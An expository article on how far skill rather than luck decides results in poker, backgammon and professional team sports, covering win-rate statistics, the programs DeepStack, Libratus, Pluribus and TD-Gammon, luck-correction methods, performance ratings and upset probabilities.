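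A low win rate can mean that the skill in a game is too easy to acquire, rather than that the game is mostly luck. In one of Bewersdorff's examples, pure luck decides the game half the time. Otherwise, the game continues as a chess ending with king and rook against king, and the players draw lots for the side with the rook. Any competent player wins with the rook, so two competent players will each win 50% of games, even though half the games end with a contest of pure skill.

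### Counting classes of player

William Robertie, a world backgammon champion, proposed an older measure, the number of "skill differentials" between the best player and the worst. One differential is a gap at which the better player wins 70 to 75% of the time. Cauwet and colleagues define the depth of a game as the length of the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. They list depths of at least 40 for Go, 16 for chess, 8 for checkers, 4 for backgammon and 1 for poker.

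This order agrees with that of Duersch and colleagues, but the numbers are rough. The list gives 14 classes for Go on a small 9 × 9 board, where the best program was about 2,200 Elo points ahead of one that moves at random. A lead of 70 points gives a 60% chance of winning, so under the 60% rule a gap of 2,200 points contains more than 30 classes. Fourteen classes would fit a threshold of about 71%, so the list seems to mix Robertie's rule with the 60% rule.

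The count also depends on the two most extreme players, so it tends to grow as more people take part. Jerdee and Newman avoid this by counting the steps between a typical pair of players, where a player one step above another has a 73% chance of winning. Their measure still depends on who is competing.

A more basic problem is that a game can have many classes and little to learn. Cauwet and colleagues give the example of a game always won by the older player, in which each person forms a separate class. Similarly, the thousand simulated players of 50%-deterministic form a thousand classes, far more than in Go, though a coin flip decides half their matches.

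Hard ceilings distort the count downward. In coin-chess, where chance decides two thirds of the games, a player must win 80% of the games decided by chess to win 60% overall, which takes a lead of 241 points instead of the 70 needed in chess. Coin-chess therefore has less than a third as many steps as chess. If the threshold for a step is a 70% win rate, coin-chess has only one class, because no player can win more than two thirds of games. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* objects to the count because coin-chess takes exactly as much knowledge as chess. Poker's single class might reflect a low ceiling, or a soft limit combined with players of similar strength.

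### A player who knows the cards in advance

Ratings and class counts both describe the people who play. Finding out what a perfect player could achieve requires analysing the rules. Van der Genugten and Borm (1991), in *Golden Ten*, proposed a scale for casino games that runs from 0 for pure chance to 100 for pure skill. Dreef (2005), in *Skill and strategy in games*, a thesis they supervised at Tilburg University, sets out a later version. It compares the average results of a beginner who plays naively, an optimal player who plays as well as anyone can without knowing the future, and a "fictive" player who learns how the cards or dice will fall before making any decision.

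The optimal player's gain over the beginner is the learning effect, and the fictive player's gain over the optimal player is the chance effect. The formula is

skill = learning effect / (learning effect + chance effect)

In a simple example, a player may pay 3 euros to roll a die and receive as many euros as it shows. The average roll is 3.5, so the optimal player always accepts and gains 0.50 euros on average. A beginner who accepts at random half the time gains 0.25. The fictive player, who knows the roll in advance, accepts only a 4, 5 or 6 and gains 1 euro on average. The learning effect is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, the chance effect is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, and the skill level is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.50), or one third.

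The chance effect measures irreducible uncertainty. No amount of practice or intelligence would earn the optimal player the other 0.50 euros. The Tilburg measure is therefore more relevant than the others to what limits a perfect player, though it is based on average winnings and doesn't give a win probability.

It has two weaknesses. First, the answer depends on how the beginner plays. In the example, the skill level is zero if the beginner always accepts and one half if the beginner always declines. Dreef devotes much of a chapter to how beginners behave. Second, someone has to work out the optimal strategy, which is simple for blackjack but difficult for poker. Dreef therefore analyses simplified poker games, including one that replaces each hand with a number between 0 and 1.

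*Average Controllability Measures for Solitaire Games* uses measures that depend only on the rules, so it doesn't require choosing what counts as a beginner, but it covers only one-player games.

The choice of method has legal consequences. According to Mikko's Game Blog, van der Genugten has used the formula in Dutch courts to help establish that fantasy sports are games of skill, and has argued the same for poker. *Measuring Skill in More-Person Games with Applications to Poker* applied a modified version to Straight Poker, a simplified game, and classed the game as one of skill, whereas Duersch and colleagues class poker as a game of chance. Both may be right, since the Tilburg method compares a beginner with an optimal player and Duersch and colleagues compare regular players with one another. Neither classification shows how often an optimal player would beat a good one.

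## How much can the best poker player win?

How much a poker player can win depends mostly on the opponents. In a two-player game, even the best player in the world would win nothing in the long run against a perfect opponent, but could win large sums from a bad one. The luck of the cards can hide the difference in skill for thousands of hands.

A hand of poker is the play between one shuffle and the next. In no-limit Texas Hold'em, the most popular variant, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up. Two players must bet before seeing their cards. The smaller bet is the small blind, and the other, twice as large, is the big blind. In four rounds of betting, players then choose whether to match the latest bet (call), raise it, or give up the hand and the chips they have already bet (fold). The last player who has not folded wins the chips or, if several remain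 at the end, the one with the best cards does.

### Edges and swings

Poker stakes range from cents to thousands of dollars, so players usually state an edge in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). Researchers often use thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb per hand), and 10 mbb per hand equals 1 bb/100. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on the poker program of that name, reports that professionals consider 50 mbb per hand, or 5 bb/100, a sizeable margin.

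Suppose a player wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 100 big blinds. The typical swing over 100 hands is then twenty times the player's edge. The square-root law from the first section gives the chance of being ahead after longer stretches of play.

| Hands played | Average winnings (big blinds) | Standard deviation (big blinds) | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
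| 100 | 5 | 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 316 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 69% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 3,162 | 94% |

So a player with what professionals call a sizeable margin is still behind after 10,000 hands about three times in ten.

Swings are larger in some games than in others. DeepStack played two-player matches in which each player started every hand with 200 big blinds, and its results imply a standard deviation of about 240 big blinds per 100 hands. At that level, a player with an edge of 5 bb/100 would be ahead after 100,000 hands only about 75% of the time.

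### What human players win

In *Quantifying Skill in Games*, Fiedler and Rock (2009) criticized earlier contributions to the legal debate over whether skill predominates in poker as unconvincing. One difficulty is that the answer depends on the number of hands played.

For *Beyond Chance?*, Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015) bought a year of records from a large poker site, covering 77 million hands of no-limit Texas Hold'em and more than 600,000 players. They ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months, then looked at how the same people did in the next six.

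Luck accounted for most of the best and worst results. The top tenth of players in the first half of the year won 32.7 bb/100 in that half and 5.1 bb/100 in the second, before the site's fees. The bottom tenth lost 36.1 bb/100 and then 5.9 bb/100. The gap between the groups shrank by more than 80%, but it would have disappeared in a game of pure chance.

To estimate how many hands it takes for skill to show, Potter van Loon and colleagues compared the best 1% of players from the first half with the worst 1%. They ranked players by win rate divided by its standard error (the typical error that luck causes in an estimate), so that a short lucky streak counted for little. They then drew the same number of hands at random from each group's second-half results and compared their winnings, repeating this 25,000 times for each number of hands. The better group was behind 47% of the time after 10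 hands, 29% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000.

The better group was ahead 75% of the time after 1,471 hands. Potter van Loon and colleagues took this as the point where skill begins to predominate, because the better player wins 75% of the time when chance settles half the contests, as in the coin-flip game. At 60 to 80 hands an hour, reaching that point takes 19 to 25 hours at one table. The median player in the records played only 71 hands.

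The figure of about 1,500 hands applies to a very wide gap in skill. Comparing the top and bottom tenths instead raises it to 6,512. The top tenth and the next tenth differed by only 0.9 bb/100 in the second half of the year. If their swings were like those in the simulations, a typical player from the top tenth would need roughly 800,000 hands to have a 75% chance of being ahead of one from the next. This fits the narrow spread of poker ratings that Duersch and colleagues found. But the two groups mostly played against other people rather than each other, and Potter van Loon and colleagues expect that skill would show much sooner if strong players played directly against weak ones.

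Fees can take a large part of an edge. The site kept 5% of most pots, up to a fixed maximum, which came to 6.6 bb per 100 hands for the average hand played. That is more than the top tenth's average edge of 5.1 bb/100. The burden was lighter at high stakes, where the maximum mattered more. Fees came to about 9 bb/100 in games with a big blind of $0.25 and about 2 bb/100 in games with a big blind of $10. Paying 2 bb/100 out of an edge of 5 bb/100 would reduce the chance of being ahead after 100,000 hands from 94% to 83% in the earlier example. (Sites return some of the fees through rewards and rebates.)

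Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, studied the 2010 World Series of Poker, a set of tournaments in which players pay an entry fee and compete for prizes. They singled out players they had reason to consider highly skilled before the series began. According to Hardboiled Poker (2011), a poker blog, these were 720 of 32,496 entrants. The skilled players earned an average return of 30.5% on their entry fees, or more than $1,200 per event, while everyone else lost an average of 15.6%, or more than $400 per event. Choosing the skilled players in advance matters because a group chosen by its results would have included many who were merely lucky. But these averages pool hundreds of players, so they are little help in estimating how often one skilled player would come out ahead over a single summer.

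### Programs against professionals

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers staged several long matches between poker programs and professionals. In 2015 the program Claudico lost an 80,000-hand match to a team of professionals by 91 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand. That margin is very large by professional standards, but Moravčík and colleagues cite the match as evidence that even 80,000 hands may be too few to separate players of considerably different skill.

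The next program, DeepStack, recalculates its strategy before each decision, looking a few actions ahead and using a neural network to estimate the value of the positions beyond. In late 2016 it played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries, one at a time, and won an average of 492 mbb per hand. Even after that many hands, luck left the margin uncertain by nearly half its size. The 95% confidence interval, the range of margins reasonably consistent with the results, extended 220 mbb either side.

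To reduce that uncertainty, Moravčík and colleagues used a technique called AIVAT, which estimates how much of each result came from luck and subtracts it. Suppose the program and its opponent have each bet 100 big blinds, one card is still to come, and the program has an 80% chance of winning. On average it gains 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 big blinds. If the card is good, the program wins 100, of which 40 is luck. If the card is bad, it loses 100, which is 160 worse than average. Subtracting the luck leaves a gain of 60 either way. The subtraction favours neither side, because the good and bad luck average out to zero:

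0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 160 = 0

In a real match nobody knows the exact value of each position, so AIVAT uses estimates. It compares the estimate after a card falls with the average estimate over all the cards that could have fallen. These differences average out to zero even if the estimates are poor, so poor estimates remove less luck without biasing the result. AIVAT also removes luck from the program's own random choices, such as whether to bluff (bet with a weak hand hoping the opponent folds), because the researchers know the probability of each choice. It cannot do the same for human choices, because nobody knows their probabilities.

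AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of DeepStack's results by 85%. By the square-root law, this gives the same precision as playing about 44 times as many hands. The estimated margin became 486 mbb per hand, give or take 40.

The correction made a large difference to individual results. Eleven professionals completed the requested 3,000 hands, and three of them finished ahead in chips. After AIVAT corrected for luck, DeepStack was ahead of all eleven, though its lead over the best of them was not statistically significant. That player had won 515 mbb per hand in chips, but his corrected result was a loss of about 70.

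In January 2017, four specialists in two-player poker played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Libratus, a program built at Carnegie Mellon University. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) reports that Libratus won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and that the probability of luck alone producing such a result was 0.0002. Libratus computed a strategy for a simplified version of poker in advance and worked out a more detailed one when a hand reached its later rounds. Overnight, it also prepared responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most.

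Pluribus, a program by the same researchers, plays the six-player game. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes two experiments of 10,000 hands each, both using AIVAT. In one, a single copy of Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, each of whom had won more than a million dollars at poker. In the other, two professionals each played separately against five copies.

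| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin (mbb per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, after AIVAT | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 486 | 20 |
| Libratus | four specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | about 40 |
| Pluribus, after AIVAT | five professionals at once | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, after AIVAT | one professional at a time | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

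DeepStack's margin was more than three times that of Libratus, but this doesn't show that it was the stronger program because, as Brown and Sandholm point out, its opponents were not specialists in the two-player game. The evidence for Pluribus is weaker. Its margin against five professionals was just under two standard errors above zero, so it was probably the better player, but its true edge could have been close to zero or close to 100 mbb per hand.

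Even with edges this large, luck can decide a short match. If Libratus's true edge was 147 mbb per hand, it would have been ahead of the specialists only about 63% of the time after 1,000 hands and about 85% of the time after 10,000. Pluribus's measured edge is almost exactly the 5 bb/100 of the earlier example, though AIVAT removed most of the swings from the results.

### The right to fold

Any player can limit an opponent's winnings by folding every hand. In a two-player game, the players alternate between the big blind and the small blind, so one who always folds loses 1 big blind on one hand and half a big blind on the next, an average of 750 mbb per hand, or 75 bb/100. Even the most skilled opponent can't win more than that from them. At a six-player table, each player posts each blind only once every six hands, so always folding loses 250 mbb per hand.

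This is a hard limit on the edge but not on the probability of finishing ahead. A player whose opponent always folds wins every hand, so they are certain to be ahead after any number of hands.

The cards do not put a low ceiling on the probability of winning a hand, because a player can win without having the best cards. In Hannum and Cabot's simulations in *Toward Legalization of Poker*, a skilled player won 97% of hands of Texas Hold'em against an opponent who acted at random. Presumably such an opponent often folds for no reason. Competent opponents rarely do, so the better player wins far fewer hands against them and has to profit by winning larger pots than they lose.

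A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand, but one who plays can lose more. Two of the eleven professionals who completed their matches against DeepStack lost about 1,000 mbb per hand. Only the top three players earned prizes, so the others may have had little reason to play carefully.

Some strong programs were in theory far easier to beat than these professionals. Moravčík and colleagues describe a test that uses full knowledge of a program's betting probabilities to search for a profitable way to play against it. The test found ways to win more than 3,000 mbb per hand from each of four programs, including leading entries in a 2016 competition. It exploited errors that arose because the programs treated similar bets or similar hands as identical. Head-to-head results between the programs did not reveal these weaknesses. Two of the competition entries, Slumbot and Act1, were within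 20 mbb per hand of each other, although the test found Slumbot considerably easier to exploit.

The same test found no way to beat DeepStack and lost more than 350 mbb per hand to it. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that DeepStack may still have weaknesses that only a more sophisticated search would find.

### Safe play and profitable play

A good enough opponent can reduce the best player's edge to nothing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. So if one of two players uses an equilibrium strategy, the other cannot do better than to play the equilibrium too. When both play it, each breaks even on average, because they swap positions after every hand and neither has an advantage under the rules. The equilibrium player therefore cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

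The limit on winnings in rock-paper-scissors also applies to one real form of poker, two-player limit Texas Hold'em. The rules fix the size of every bet, which leaves fewer than 10^14 decision points, and Moravčík and colleagues note that a program called Cepheus essentially solved the game in 2015. No player, however intelligent, could expect to win more than a trivial amount per hand from it. The two-player no-limit game has more than 10^160 decision points. The programs DeepStack and Libratus only approximate an equilibrium in it, and nobody knows how much a perfect player would win from them.

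Equilibrium play is safe but does not win the most from weak opponents. In one example, a player in the last round of a hand can bet 10 big blinds into a pot of 10 or give up. If the player bets, the opponent can call or fold. The player has a strong hand a quarter of the time and a weak one otherwise, and the opponent's hand beats the weak hands and loses to the strong ones.

At equilibrium, the player bets every strong hand and one in six weak hands, which makes one bluff for every two strong bets. Calling risks 10 big blinds to win 20 and would win a third of the time, so the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. An opponent at equilibrium calls half the time, so bluffing breaks even on average. The table compares the equilibrium strategy with one that bets every hand.

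| Opponent's behaviour | Average winnings at equilibrium (big blinds) | Average winnings from betting every hand (big blinds) |
|---|---|---|
| Calls half the time | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Folds 80% of the time | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Always calls | 3.75 | −2.5 |

Against an opponent who folds too often, betting every hand earns twice as much as the equilibrium strategy. If the opponent notices and starts calling, betting every hand loses money. The equilibrium strategy earns the same in both cases, so it isn't hurt when the opponent adjusts, but it also doesn't profit from the excessive folding.

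An equilibrium strategy does profit from other mistakes. If the opponent in this example called with a hand that could not even beat a bluff, every call would lose 10 big blinds. Players can make many such mistakes in no-limit poker, which is why programs that never tried to exploit anyone could still win so much from professionals.

In principle, a player could start with the equilibrium strategy and move away from it as the opponent's weaknesses became clear, but Brown and Sandholm decided against this for Libratus and Pluribus. Exploiting an opponent makes a player exploitable, except in certain restricted forms, and outside small games the existing methods needed too many hands to learn an opponent's habits as well as people do. Libratus therefore used its opponents' bets mainly to find gaps in its own strategy, and Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents at all.

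An equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average only when there are two players. To show why, Brown and Sandholm describe a game in which several players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player picks a different one, they will probably end up unevenly spaced. Six-player poker may have a similar problem. Pluribus beat professionals without any proof that its strategy would not lose on average, and nobody has established how much a better player could win from it.

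## How far do the dice limit a backgammon player?

A perfect backgammon player would beat a world-class human only a little more than half the time, perhaps 52 to 54% in the shortest matches and 56 to 59% in matches to 13 points. These are estimates, because no perfect player exists to test. But the best programs now play well enough to show roughly how much world-class humans lose through their mistakes, and so how much a perfect player could gain.

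### Dice, points and the doubling cube

In backgammon, two players roll two dice to race 15 checkers each around a board in opposite directions, and the first to take all their checkers off wins. Players can also send a lone enemy checker back to the start by landing on it, or build blocks that slow the opponent's checkers. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, estimates that players have about 20 legal moves per roll, which leaves considerable room for skill.

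A win is normally worth one point. It is worth two if the loser has not taken off any checkers and, rarely, three. People play for money, at a fixed stake per point, or in matches won by the first player to reach an agreed number of points.

Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stakes, which players track with a large die called the doubling cube. The opponent can refuse and lose the current stake, or accept and gain the sole right to make the next double. If the stake is one point and the opponent's chance of winning is p, accepting is worth 2 × (2p − 1) points on average and refusing loses 1 point, so accepting is better when p is above 25%. Double wins and later doubles change this figure somewhat. Ross, Benjamin and Munson (2019), in *Estimating Winning Probabilities in Backgammon Races*, note that players often need to estimate p in their heads to within one percentage point.

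The doubling cube makes results vary much more, but it also widens the better player's margin. Strehl's *PureTD* (2026) reports matches of up to ten million games between the program of that name and its rivals. The margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points per game without the cube and 2.8 with it. One rival, GNU Backgammon, lost by an average of 0.046 points per game without the cube and 0.085 with it. The margin and the standard deviation both roughly doubled, so the cube hardly changed the number of games the better player needs to pull ahead.

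In about two games per million, two programs kept redoubling in a position that neither played well. One such game was worth 2^27 points, or about 134 million. That single game, out of ten million, raised PureTD's average margin over its opponent from 0.027 to about 13 points per game. The square-root law is of little use when a single game can outweigh all the others, so Strehl counted no game as more than 128 points.

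A weaker player can use the doubling cube to increase the role of luck. Pack's *Limiting Gammonish Volatility* describes a World Championship final in which Slava Pryadkin, who knew he was the underdog, redoubled whenever he had a chance to win 4, 8 or even 12 points at a time.

### Ratings and match length

The First Internet Backgammon Server (FIBS), an early site for online play, adapted Elo's formula to allow for the length of a match. Free Range Stats' *Simulating backgammon players' Elo ratings* (2015), a blog post, gives the version stated on the site:

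win probability = 1 − 1 / (10^(D × √N / 2000) + 1)

A backgammon player with a rating lead of D is expected to win an N-point match with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−D√N / 2000)). In a 25-point match, √N / 2000 is 1/400, and the formula is the same as Elo's formula for chess. In a one-point match, the same lead counts for only a fifth as much.

If the better player's rating is 300 points higher, the exponent for a one-point match is 300 × 1 / 2000 = 0.15. The odds are 10^0.15, or 1.41 to 1, so the better player wins about 59% of the time. In a 25-point match, the exponent is 300 × 5 / 2000 = 0.75, the odds are 5.6 to 1, and the better player wins about 85% of the time.

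| Rating lead | 1-point match | 5-point match | 11-point match | 25-point match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| 300 | 59% | 68% | 76% | 85% |
| 600 | 67% | 82% | 91% | 97% |

The square root presumably comes from the square-root law. But an N-point match is not N independent rounds, because one game can be worth several points and the score affects how both sides should use the doubling cube. The blog's author sees no strong theoretical reason for the square root.

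### TD-Gammon against the champions

In 1979 BKG 9.8, a program by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1. Berliner's account in *Backgammon AI* calls it the first defeat of a world champion by a machine in a recognised intellectual activity. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he attributed the win largely to better dice. This is plausible, because under the FIBS formula a player rated 200 points below an opponent would be expected to win 35% of their 7-point matches.

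TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, was much stronger. Its neural network estimated the chance of each possible result from any position, and the program chose the move with the best estimate. It began by playing randomly and learned by playing against itself. After each move, training adjusted the network to bring its earlier estimates closer to its latest one, and at the end of the game closer to the actual result. Tesauro thinks the dice helped by leading the program into positions it might otherwise never have tried.

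Three versions played leading humans. The last column of the table shows how far luck alone would typically move the total, assuming the standard deviation of 2.8 points per game implied by Strehl's results.

| Version | Games | Net result (points) | Typical swing from luck (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 51 | −13 | 20 |
| 2.0 | 38 | −7 | 17 |
| 2.1 | 40 | −1 | 18 |

All of these results are within one standard deviation of zero. A program as good as its opponents could easily have lost 13 points in 51 games, and so could one that was a quarter of a point per game worse.

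Experts who studied TD-Gammon's decisions provided better evidence of its strength than its match results did. Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played all 40 games against version 2.1, judged it to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. Detecting an edge of 0.03 points per game from results alone, with 98% confidence, would take about 35,000 games.

Experts also checked individual moves with rollouts, in which a computer plays out the position after each possible move thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a move that left a checker exposed. TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured a different move, and within a few years the old one had almost disappeared from tournaments.

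In 1998 TD-Gammon lost a 100-game series by 8 points to Malcolm Davis, one of its 1991 opponents. According to an encyclopedia entry, *TD Gammon*, it lost mainly because of a single game, which it lost by 32 points. It was 24 points ahead over the other 99 games. In *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), Tesauro claimed that the program surpassed even the best humans when it looked a few moves ahead.

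### Grading each decision

Strong programs can now grade a human's play without relying on who won. A program estimates the equity of the position after each legal move, which is the number of points the player would win from it on average. A player who doesn't choose the best move loses the difference in equity.

Suppose a player has two checkers left, four and two steps from the end, and still has a 1 to play. The opponent is certain to finish on the next turn. Moving the nearer checker leaves the pair four steps and one step away, where 29 of the 36 possible rolls win, while moving the other leaves them three and two steps away, where only 25 do. Ignoring the doubling cube, the first move has an equity of 29/36 − 7/36 = 0.61 points and the second 25/36 − 11/36 = 0.39. The second move therefore loses 0.22 points on average, and it is a mistake even if the next roll wins. Free Range Stats'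 *Skill v luck in determining backgammon winners* (2016) gives 0.02 as the usual threshold for an error and 0.08 for a blunder.

The performance rating (PR) is 500 times the average equity lost per unforced decision, so lower is better. The Backgammon Masters Awarding Body gives the title of Grand Master for a PR of 4 or below and Super Grand Master, which only two living players hold, for 2.5 or below. The table combines Strehl's figures for programs with the bands in PlayStrategy's *play and analyse backgammon with gnubg*.

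| Player | PR |
|---|---|
| Beginner | 22.5 or more |
| Intermediate | 12.5–17.5 |
| World class | 2.5–5 |
| GNU Backgammon, no look-ahead | 2.21 |
| PureTD, no look-ahead | 0.80 |
| GNU Backgammon, looking two turns ahead | 0.51 |
| PureTD, looking two turns ahead | 0.29 |

A player's performance rating (PR) from one match is noisy, because some matches involve harder decisions than others. *Confidence intervals for PR* (Madsen, 2025) estimates that each player makes only about 230 decisions in a 17-point match.

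Strehl's ratings come from eXtreme Gammon, one of the strongest commercial programs, so they partly measure agreement with it. In one position, eXtreme Gammon rated a move favoured by Strehl's larger networks as a blunder that lost at least 0.2 points, but in rollouts with PureTD the same move came out ahead by about 0.1 points.

### Subtracting the luck

The same estimates can measure luck. The luck of a roll is the equity after it, assuming the player makes the best move, minus the average equity over all possible rolls. The player who made the mistake in the example had an equity of 0.39 before the last roll. A winning roll raises it to 1, which is 0.61 points of good luck, and a losing roll lowers it to −1, which is 1.39 points of bad luck. *Luck analysis*, a page of the GNU Backgammon manual, gives 0.6 as the threshold for a "very lucky" roll.

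Equity changes only when somebody rolls the dice or makes a mistake. Since the game starts level, adding up the changes gives

result = net luck + net skill

where net skill is the equity the opponent lost through mistakes minus the equity the player lost. *Backgammon Articles*, a collection on the website Backgammon Galore, calls this a folklore theorem.

Suppose a backgammon player wins 60% of games worth one point each, and skill contributes the same amount in every game, equal to the average gain of 0.2 points. Luck must then have contributed 0.8 points in each win and −1.2 points in each loss. Luck averages out to zero, but the better player was the luckier one in 60% of games. A player who looks only at who had better luck in each game will therefore conclude that skill hardly matters.

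To find out who played better, analysts subtract the net luck from the result. As with AIVAT in poker, errors in the program's equity estimates do not bias the answer. Adding up each player's errors can be biased, because it favours players whose style resembles the program's. Strehl notes that with a strong program the correction can reduce the variance by a factor of ten or more, so a tenth as many games give the same precision.

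In hypergammon, a variant with three checkers a side, programs have the exact equity of every position. *Hyper Fun 05. Luck and Skill* explains that the luck in a game can therefore be calculated exactly rather than estimated.

### How often would a perfect player win?

A perfect player would have a PR of zero. In Strehl's matches, a program lost about 0.06 more points per game for each additional point of PR. If human errors do about as much damage, a perfect player would win an average of 0.15 points per game from a world-class human with a PR of 2.5, and 0.24 from one with a PR of 4. These edges are small compared with a standard deviation of 2.8.

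The best evidence for matches is how often humans with different PRs beat one another. Chow (2023), in a forum post, describes a study by Benjamin, Stubbe and Martonosi of about 19,000 matches of 5 to 17 points. When the players' PRs differed by D points, with D at least 1, the better player won (50.32 + 2.23 × D) per cent of the time. Surprisingly, match length made no difference. One explanation they suggested was that errors have little effect on the chance of winning until near the end of a match.

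A larger dataset contradicts the finding about match length. OpenGammon's *Win Probability by PR Difference*, based on 3.3 million matches, reports that a player with a 10-point advantage in PR wins between 59.7% and 73.4% of the time, depending on match length. The table uses these as the figures for 1-point and 13-point matches, scaled down to PR gaps of 2.5 and 4. For 13-point matches, the results are almost exactly the same as those from the smaller study's formula. The money-game rows use the square-root law.

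| Contest | Perfect player's chance against a PR of 2.5 | Against a PR of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1-point match | 52% | 54% |
| 13-point match | 56% | 59% |
| 100 games for money | 70% | 80% |
| 1,000 games for money | 95% | over 99% |

Match length also matters less in these data than the FIBS formula implies. Under the formula, going from 1 to 13 points multiplies the log odds by √13, or about 3.6, but the rise from 59.7% to 73.4% multiplies them by only 2.6. Even if the formula held for longer matches, a 25-point match would raise the perfect player's chances only to about 58% and 63%.

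These figures could be too low for a player trying to beat a particular human. A PR of zero means making the best moves against a perfect opponent. A player who steered the game towards positions that humans handle badly might win more often, much as a poker player can earn more than the equilibrium strategy would against someone who folds too often. Nobody seems to have measured how much this would add in backgammon.

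Against weaker opponents, the dice leave much more room for skill. Free Range Stats estimates that a master beats a beginner in about 75% of one-point matches and nearly all matches to 11 points or more. In the OpenGammon data, the better player wins less often, taking at most 67% of one-point matches and 83% of 13-point matches even at the widest gaps in PR.

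## How often does the better side win in sport?

In professional baseball, the better of two randomly chosen teams wins about 56% of games on neutral ground. A perfect backgammon player would win about the same share of 13-point matches against a world-class human. The baseball figure is low partly because of luck and partly because the teams are so closely matched, and it is hard to separate the two causes using league results.

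### Team strengths from betting odds

*How often does the best team win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2018) compared four North American leagues: the NBA (basketball), the NFL (American football), the NHL (ice hockey) and MLB (baseball). It used the odds that bookmakers offered shortly before each of more than 55,000 games between 2006 and 2016, because win-loss records are a poor basis for comparing leagues. An NFL team played only 16 games in a regular season and a baseball team played 162, so luck distorted the NFL's records far more.

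Betting odds are easy to convert into win probabilities. For example, the odds on one game implied a 55.9% chance of winning for the Chicago Cubs and 46.1% for the Arizona Diamondbacks. The two add up to 102% because the bookmaker builds in a profit. Dividing both by 1.02 gives 54.8% and 45.2%. Lopez and colleagues found no sign of bias in probabilities calculated this way in any of the four leagues.

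From these probabilities they estimated the strength of every team in every week, allowing for home advantage. An average team has a strength of 0, and a team with a strength of 1 beats an average team 73.1% of the time on neutral ground. The formula is the same as Elo's but uses a different unit. They then drew 1,000 random pairs of teams in each league and worked out how likely the better team was to win. The last column of the table shows the result of the same formula for the highest and lowest weekly strengths in each league, which may come from different seasons.

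| League | Standard deviation of team strength | Better team's median win probability | Strongest team against weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 0.66 | 67% | 98% |
| NFL | 0.56 | 64% | 97% |
| NHL | 0.25 | 57% | 87% |
| MLB | 0.18 | 56% | 74% |

Playing at home matters almost as much as being the better team. Between equal teams, the home side wins 62% of the time in the NBA and 54% in baseball. In a typical NBA pairing, the better team therefore wins about 77% of the games it plays at home but only about 55% of those it plays away.

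A longer series makes the better team more likely to win, but its chances rise slowly when its edge is small. In *Part II*, a blog post about the same research, Lopez reports that the better of two NBA playoff teams wins a best-of-seven series about 80% of the time, compared with just above 60% in the NHL and baseball. To match the NBA's 80%, the NFL would need a best-of-11 series, the NHL a best-of-51 and baseball a best-of-75. A whole tournament gives the best team more chances to lose. When Lopez and colleagues simulated playoffs made up of best-of-seven rounds, the best team won the title about 37% of the time in the NBA and NFL, 19% in the NHL and 17% in baseball.

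Lopez illustrates how people misread such results with the Washington Capitals, who had the best regular season in the NHL in 2016–17. They were 58% favourites in their second-round series against Pittsburgh and took more shots in all seven games, but lost the series. A television commentator urged them to rethink their whole philosophy. They won the title a year later, although the odds had ranked them the least likely of the last eight teams to do so.

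### A fixed chance of an upset

A simpler measure, which needs no betting odds, is how often the team with the worse record wins. In *Parity and Predictability of Competitions*, Ben-Naim, Vazquez and Redner calculated this as an average upset probability, q, for each league by reconstructing the standings on each date across more than 300,000 games. They counted a draw as half an upset. The last column of the table comes from later simulations by Ben-Naim and colleagues, which used nearly the same values of q and seasons of realistic length.

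| League | Upset probability (q) | Chance that the strongest team finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| English football, top division | 45.2% | not simulated |
| MLB | 44.1% | 31% |
| NHL | 41.4% | 32% |
| NBA | 36.5% | 45% |
| NFL | 36.4% | 30% |

The model behind these simulations is the one from the first section, in which the weaker team always has the same chance q of winning. The ceiling on a team's share of wins follows in one step. Suppose a team is stronger than a share F of its opponents. It beats those opponents with probability 1 − q and the others with probability q, so over a long period

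share of games won = F × (1 − q) + (1 − F) × q = q + (1 − 2q) × F

The weakest team (F = 0) wins a share q of its games, and the strongest (F = 1) wins 1 − q, which is 55.9% in baseball and 63.6% in the NFL.

Real teams can exceed the model's ceiling. The New England Patriots won all 16 of their regular-season games in 2007, which a team with a 63.6% chance in each game would do about once in 1,400 seasons. Lopez and colleagues estimate the Patriots' peak strength at 1.91, which means an 87% chance against an average team. At that rate, a perfect season happens about once in nine attempts. Ben-Naim and colleagues acknowledge that the model fits worse as games become more predictable. In the NBA, the q that best reproduces the final standings is 31.6%, well below the 36.5% they counted. The model's hard ceiling therefore describes these sports poorly, although q is still a convenient average.

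### Leagues and knockouts

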